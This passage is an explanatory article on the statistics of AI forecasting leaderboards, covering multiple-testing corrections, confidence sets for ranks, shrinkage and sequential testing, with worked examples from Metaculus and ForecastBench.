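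Metaculus collects new human forecasts each season, so its comparison needs no difficulty adjustment. According to *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, its professionals answer a subset of the bots' questions, and both groups forecast before the community's prediction is visible. However, the sample is small, with only 100 shared questions planned. In summer 2026 the team scores were almost equal, but Wilson reports that individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

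## From pairwise tests to a ranking of many models

A paired test compares two models chosen in advance, while a leaderboard compares dozens or hundreds at once, and readers mostly look at the top-ranked model. Both the number of models and the focus on the top one make it easy to mistake chance differences for skill.

### Twenty equally good models

Suppose twenty models are equally accurate, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 0.0033, as with 3,000 questions and a design effect of 4. Each model's average score then has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 0.0033/√2, or 0.0023. Twenty draws from a normal distribution typically span 3.7 standard deviations, so the top and bottom models will typically be about 0.009 Brier points apart. Model A's lead of 0.005 over model B would not stand out in that ranking.

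Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all twenty are equally good, an average of 9.5 pairs will still differ significantly at the 5% level, and there is a 92% chance that at least one pair will. The top-ranked model will seem significantly better than about four of the other 19.

| Equally good models | Pairs | Expected false positives | Typical gap between first and last | Average luck in the leader's score |
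|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 0.0087 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 248 | 0.0117 | 0.0058 |

The last column shows how much the leader's score overstates its skill on average because of selection. A model's score is right on average if one picks the model in advance, but a model in first place has usually had good luck. On new questions, the leader of twenty equally skilled models would on average score 0.0043 worse, which would put it in the middle of the table. The effect is smaller when true skill varies a lot compared with the noise, because the best model then usually leads even without good luck.

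The simplest remedy is to choose the leader on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. Metaculus does this when it compares bots with professional forecasters. In spring 2026 it ranked the bots on 198 scored questions that the professionals had not answered, then scored a team of the top ten on the 99 questions shared with the professionals. The team's narrow loss to the professionals is therefore free of this bias.

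### Correcting for many tests

Corrections for multiple tests control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of even one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Holm's method controls the family-wise rate:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
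3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/m, and finds the last one at or below its threshold. It treats that result and every result before it as significant.

Here are both methods for eight invented models, each tested against the same baseline.

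| Model | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | Yes | 0.0063 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0188 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.0100 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0313 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0438 | No |
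| 8 | 0.60 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Without a correction, six models would differ significantly from the baseline. The Holm correction leaves three, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves five. Model 4 is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg even though it misses its own threshold, because model 5 meets a later one.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits the question "which models beat the baseline?" because the answer is a list, and a list of forty models is still useful with two mistakes in it. Holm's method suits the question "is the leader best?" because a single mistake can make the answer wrong. The leader is usually significantly ahead of some rivals but not others, and Holm's method shows which rivals one can rule out with a 5% risk of any error. If the leader is significantly ahead of every rival in separate two-sided tests, the claim that it is best hardly needs a correction, because twenty equal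 models would produce a leader that far ahead of the runner-up less than once in a thousand leaderboards.

Holm's guarantee holds no matter how the tests are correlated. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to have a form of positive correlation. One-sided comparisons with a shared baseline usually have this positive correlation.

In a Metaculus survey of bot makers, no result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The survey tested whether 33 features of the bots were related to their scores in the spring tournament. Four features had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. The lowest, 0.007, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Its q-value, the lowest false discovery rate at which it would count as significant, was 0.238. With only about 40 bots in each test, the survey could easily have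 missed real effects.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A corrected test shows which pairs differ, but readers of a leaderboard often want to know how far they can trust a model's position. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, construct an interval for the rank itself. For one model among p models, it works as follows:

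1. Calculate the model's score difference from each of the others, with its standard error.
2. Simulate how large the largest of these differences, in standard errors, would get by chance. Take the value that chance exceeds 5% of the time.
3. Build an interval around each difference with this value in place of 1.96.
4. Count the models that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse. The possible ranks run from the first count plus one to p minus the second count.

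If a model on a leaderboard of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of ranks 1 to 6, no model is clearly better than it, 14 are clearly worse, and five are too close to distinguish from it. The six ranks are not equally likely, and the interval is not evidence that the six models are tied. Intervals built this way contain the true rank 95% of the time.

The method has two versions. The single version is for a model chosen before anyone saw the results. The simultaneous version covers all the ranks at once, so it is the right one for a model chosen because it ranked first. It requires larger gaps between models, as these figures for twenty models show.

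| Claim | Differences involved | Standard errors needed | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A differs from B, both named in advance | 1 | 1.96 | 0.0064 |
| The rank of one model named in advance | 19 | 2.9 | 0.0095 |
| The ranks of all 20 models | 190 | 3.5 | 0.0116 |

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for this and applies it to the 2018 PISA mathematics scores of 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7 to 23. Twelve countries could have been in the top five.

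The software takes the scores and their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each score and the covariance of every pair. The PISA example treats the countries' scores as independent, but models on a forecasting benchmark share questions, so an analyst has to estimate the covariances from the question-level scores, clustering related questions where necessary. One error bar per model is not enough, because it can't represent how the noise in a difference varies from pair to pair. In Wang's example of two similar models and a very different baseline, the difference between the similar models has far less noise than either one's difference from the baseline.

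If we redraw the questions many times and rank the models in each redraw, the middle 95% of a model's ranks is not a reliable 95% confidence interval for its true rank. PISA has published ranges of this kind, but Mogstad and colleagues show that they don't have the stated coverage when there are more than two competitors, and earlier work found that they do badly when true values are close. The redraws centre on the observed scores, so a model that ranked high by luck tends to rank high again.

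### The model confidence set

Someone choosing a model may only care which ones could be the best. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a way to find them by elimination. The procedure starts with every model's score on every question, or in every round if questions within a round are correlated.

1. Put all the models in the set.
2. For each model, calculate how much worse its average score is than the average of the whole set, in standard errors. Find the largest value.
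3. Use the bootstrap to estimate how large this value would get if all the models in the set were equally good.
4. If the real value is above the 95% point, remove that model and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

With enough data, the remaining set contains the best model at least 95% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't raise the error rate, because the procedure tends to remove weak models first and stops at the first test that finds no significant difference. The method also gives each model a p-value, and the 95% set contains the models whose p-values are at least 0.05.

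The test in step 3 and the removal in step 4 have to use the same measure. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) published a correction because a programming error had paired one test with another test's removal rule in their simulations and in one of their two applications.

If the set contains 12 models, the data can't rule out any of them as the best, and some may remain only because their scores are noisy. Hansen and colleagues found that few inflation forecasts survived in a period when inflation was volatile, but they expected the method to eliminate fewer in a later, calmer period, which contained little information about which forecasts were best. The method also doesn't compare models with a baseline, such as the market price. The *Module Reference* for arch, a Python package, lists a separate procedure by Romano and Wolf that returns all the models superior to a benchmark.

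### Shrinkage as an alternative

The Bayesian alternative changes the estimates themselves. A hierarchical model assumes that the models' true scores come from a common distribution, estimates how widely that distribution spreads, and pulls every observed score towards the average. The share of its distance from the average that a model keeps is

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + noise variance).

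Suppose the observed scores of twenty models have a standard deviation of 0.0040, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.0023. The variance of the true scores is then about 0.0040² − 0.0023², or two thirds of the observed variance, so each model's estimate keeps two thirds of its observed distance from the average. A leader that scores 0.0080 better than average gets an estimate 0.0053 better than average. Model A's lead over B shrinks from 0.0050 to 0.0033, and the probability that A is really better is about 89%. If all twenty models were equally good, the observed spread would be about what noise alone produces, and the estimates would be nearly equal.

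Estimates for models with fewer questions shrink more toward the average, which can change the ranking. A newcomer with a quarter as many questions would keep only a third of its distance from the average. If it scored 0.010 better than average, its estimate would shrink to 0.0033 better, putting it behind the leader it appeared to beat.

Bayesian statisticians, including Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima (2012), argue that shrinkage usually makes corrections unnecessary. Holm's method makes significance harder to reach but leaves the leader's inflated score unchanged, while shrinkage also lowers the score. These statisticians also object to testing for exact equality, since two different models are hardly ever exactly equal. And under a correction, adding eighty weak models to a leaderboard can mean that the difference between models A and B is no longer significant, although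 nothing about A or B has changed.

Defenders of corrections answer that the corrections' error rates hold however the true scores are distributed, whereas shrinkage depends on an assumed distribution. A leaderboard that mixes new systems with two-year-old ones may have two groups of scores instead of one bell curve, and shrinkage would pull a truly exceptional model's score too far towards the average. With only five or six models, it is also hard to estimate how widely the true scores spread.

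Shrinkage is more useful for choosing a model or estimating next season's gap. A corrected test makes it easier to defend a public claim that one company's model beats another's, because critics can't blame the result on the distribution that shrinkage assumes.

### Metaculus's top ten bots

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. The average peer scores of the top ten ranged from 13.2 to 18.9. Metaculus says their 95% intervals were about 8.5 points wide, but the widths in its table average 9.0. Here are five of the ten, with question counts calculated from their total and average scores.

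| Rank | Bot | Average peer score | 95% interval | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 | 288 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 | 290 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 | 228 |
| 9 | mmBot | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 | 290 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 | 270 |

Metaculus concludes that none of the ten bots clearly stands out. If their errors were independent, the scores of ten equally good bots with intervals this wide would typically span about seven points, more than the 5.7 observed. Selecting the ten for their high scores also narrows the spread, so the small spread doesn't prove that they are equally good. Paired tests on the question-level scores might still find differences between some of them.

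The bots are ranked by total score, and each question a bot skips counts as zero, the average peer score. This is a crude form of shrinkage. It explains why Preseen-Chestnut came fifth with almost the same average as the runner-up. Another bot, which answered only 51 questions, had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st.

Higher reasoning effort won all eight of Metaculus's comparisons, and such results can be stronger evidence together than separately. GPT-5.1 had one of the clearer gaps, 11.3 points against 4.6. An unpaired test of that gap gives a p-value of about 0.012, which would not be significant under Holm's method with eight tests, since the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00625. A better test than the earlier sign test on all eight pairs would average the eight differences on each question and run one paired test on those averages. This tests a single hypothesis,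 so it needs no correction, and it accounts for the shared questions.

### 527 tests against the market price

Dominus used a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% for the earlier finding that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries were worse than the market price and none was demonstrably better. The tests cover entries with at least 50 resolved market questions.

Without the correction, only 437 were significantly worse. A correction can add discoveries when most of the differences are real. With 442 discoveries, the last p-value threshold is 0.05 × 442/527, or about 0.042. Requiring an entry's 95% interval to lie wholly on the worse side is stricter, because it means a one-sided p-value below 0.025. The five extra discoveries are therefore consistent with a correction of one-sided p-values.

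Without a correction, two entries did significantly better than the price: Cassi AI's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median, with 0.017. The next lowest p-value was 0.035. Among 527 tests, a p-value of 0.004 would pass a correction only if at least 42 other entries had p-values about as low. Dominus also points out that 90 entries were not significantly worse than the price, and that if none of them had a real edge, chance would put about two of them significantly ahead, which matches the number observed.

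Dominus nevertheless reports the two p-values without a correction, because others had already singled out these entries. The Forecasting Research Institute had highlighted Cassi in its July report, and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters in its reply. If the two entries are treated as their own family, both remain significant under Holm's correction.

The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human comparison group since 2024, before anyone knew how they would score. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it had risen to the top of the leaderboard. Dominus's test uses largely the same resolved questions, so Cassi's score may still be inflated even though it was selected before the analysis. Questions that resolve after the July report would give a fairer test.

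Both results also rely on the assumption that questions are independent. A design effect of about 1.7 would raise the superforecasters' p-value above 0.05, and one of about 2.6 would do the same for Cassi.

### Leaderboards that update every night

ForecastBench updates its leaderboard nightly, so someone could test the difference between two models every night and announce a result the first time p falls below 0.05. If the models are equally good, testing five times at even intervals as independent questions accumulate raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%. Testing ten times raises it to 19%, and 50 times to 32%. With unlimited tests, a significant difference is certain to appear eventually. Fixing the date of the final test in advance avoids this problem, even if people watch the leaderboard in the meantime.

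According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market index on 29 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its report on parity on 16 July. If such a crossing helps prompt a report, the report's timing depends on the data, and an ordinary p-value doesn't account for that.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed methods that stay valid however often the results are checked. Their confidence sequence gives an interval for each moment, and with 95% probability, every interval contains the true average score difference up to that moment. They compared the Brier scores of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight with those of Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. From about the 10,000th game on, the intervals showed the betting odds ahead.

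This protection widens the intervals. In a simple version with a known variance, the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, so reaching the same width takes about 2.4 times as many questions. On 3,000 independent questions, A's lead over B would be barely significant.

The same idea can be expressed as a bet. An analyst starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that A is never expected to beat B. After each question, the analyst multiplies the money by

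1 + stake × (B's score − A's score).

With a stake of 0.5, the riot question from earlier would multiply the money by 1.035 if the answer is yes and by 0.935 if it is no. If the hypothesis is true, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units, or 40 for a test in both directions.

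Over 3,000 independent questions, betting on A would turn 1 unit into about 85. But the bets are only fair if each question's outcome is uncertain given everything that came before. With 300 clusters of ten, the analyst should make one bet per cluster, on its average score difference. That turns 1 unit into less than 2, which is hardly any evidence that A is better.

Winning this bet shows only that A was expected to do better at some point. Choe and Ramdas illustrate this with a forecaster that is slightly better on Sundays but worse on the other six days of the week. They also offer a version that tests which forecaster is better on average, which is closer to what a leaderboard is meant to measure.

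Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to many models in *Sequential model confidence sets*. They simulated 49 forecasters over 1,000 time steps, with one clear best forecaster. When they recalculated the ordinary model confidence set as data came in, the probability that it kept the best forecaster at every step was only about 80%, instead of the intended 90%. Their sequential version never dropped the best forecaster, but it was cautious and still contained about eight forecasters at the end. In a study of wind-gust forecasts, some methods left the set and later returned as their relative accuracy changed. A leaderboard whose models age at different rates could also need to let models leave and return.

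### Choosing the best prompt or subset afterwards

Selection also happens before a model reaches the leaderboard. Suppose a developer tries ten new prompts on 300 old questions, and none is any better than the original. If the per-question score differences between prompts have a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of the ten will on average look 0.0019 better than the original. The chance that at least one looks significantly better in a two-sided test at the 5% level is about 14%, compared with 2.5% for a single prompt. A correction for multiple testing has to count all ten prompts, including those the developer did not report.

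Analysts have even more choices when they compare models on subsets of questions. ForecastBench has nine question sources and several time horizons, and analysts can also divide the questions by topic or month. If two equally good models answer 20 independent groups of questions, the chance of a significant difference in at least one group is 64%. A company could then truthfully announce that its model is significantly better on, say, economic questions.

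In Metaculus's spring comparison, the bot team lost to the professionals overall but beat them by 3.5 points on numeric questions, where it had lost by 23.2 in the second quarter of 2025. There were only 27 numeric questions, and Metaculus advises readers not to put much trust in such breakdowns. Metaculus also tested different team sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and a team of four did best. Metaculus kept the ten-bot team as its main result. Switching to four bots after seeing the scores would have slightly overstated the bots' performance.

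As with the top model in a table, the remedy is to test only the winning prompt on separate questions. A random split isn't enough when questions are correlated, because questions about the same war could land in both halves, and a prompt that was lucky on them in one half would tend to be lucky in the other. Splitting by cluster is safer, as is choosing the prompt on earlier rounds and testing it on later ones. For subsets, the equivalent is to write down the groups of interest before the questions resolve and report the results for all of them.
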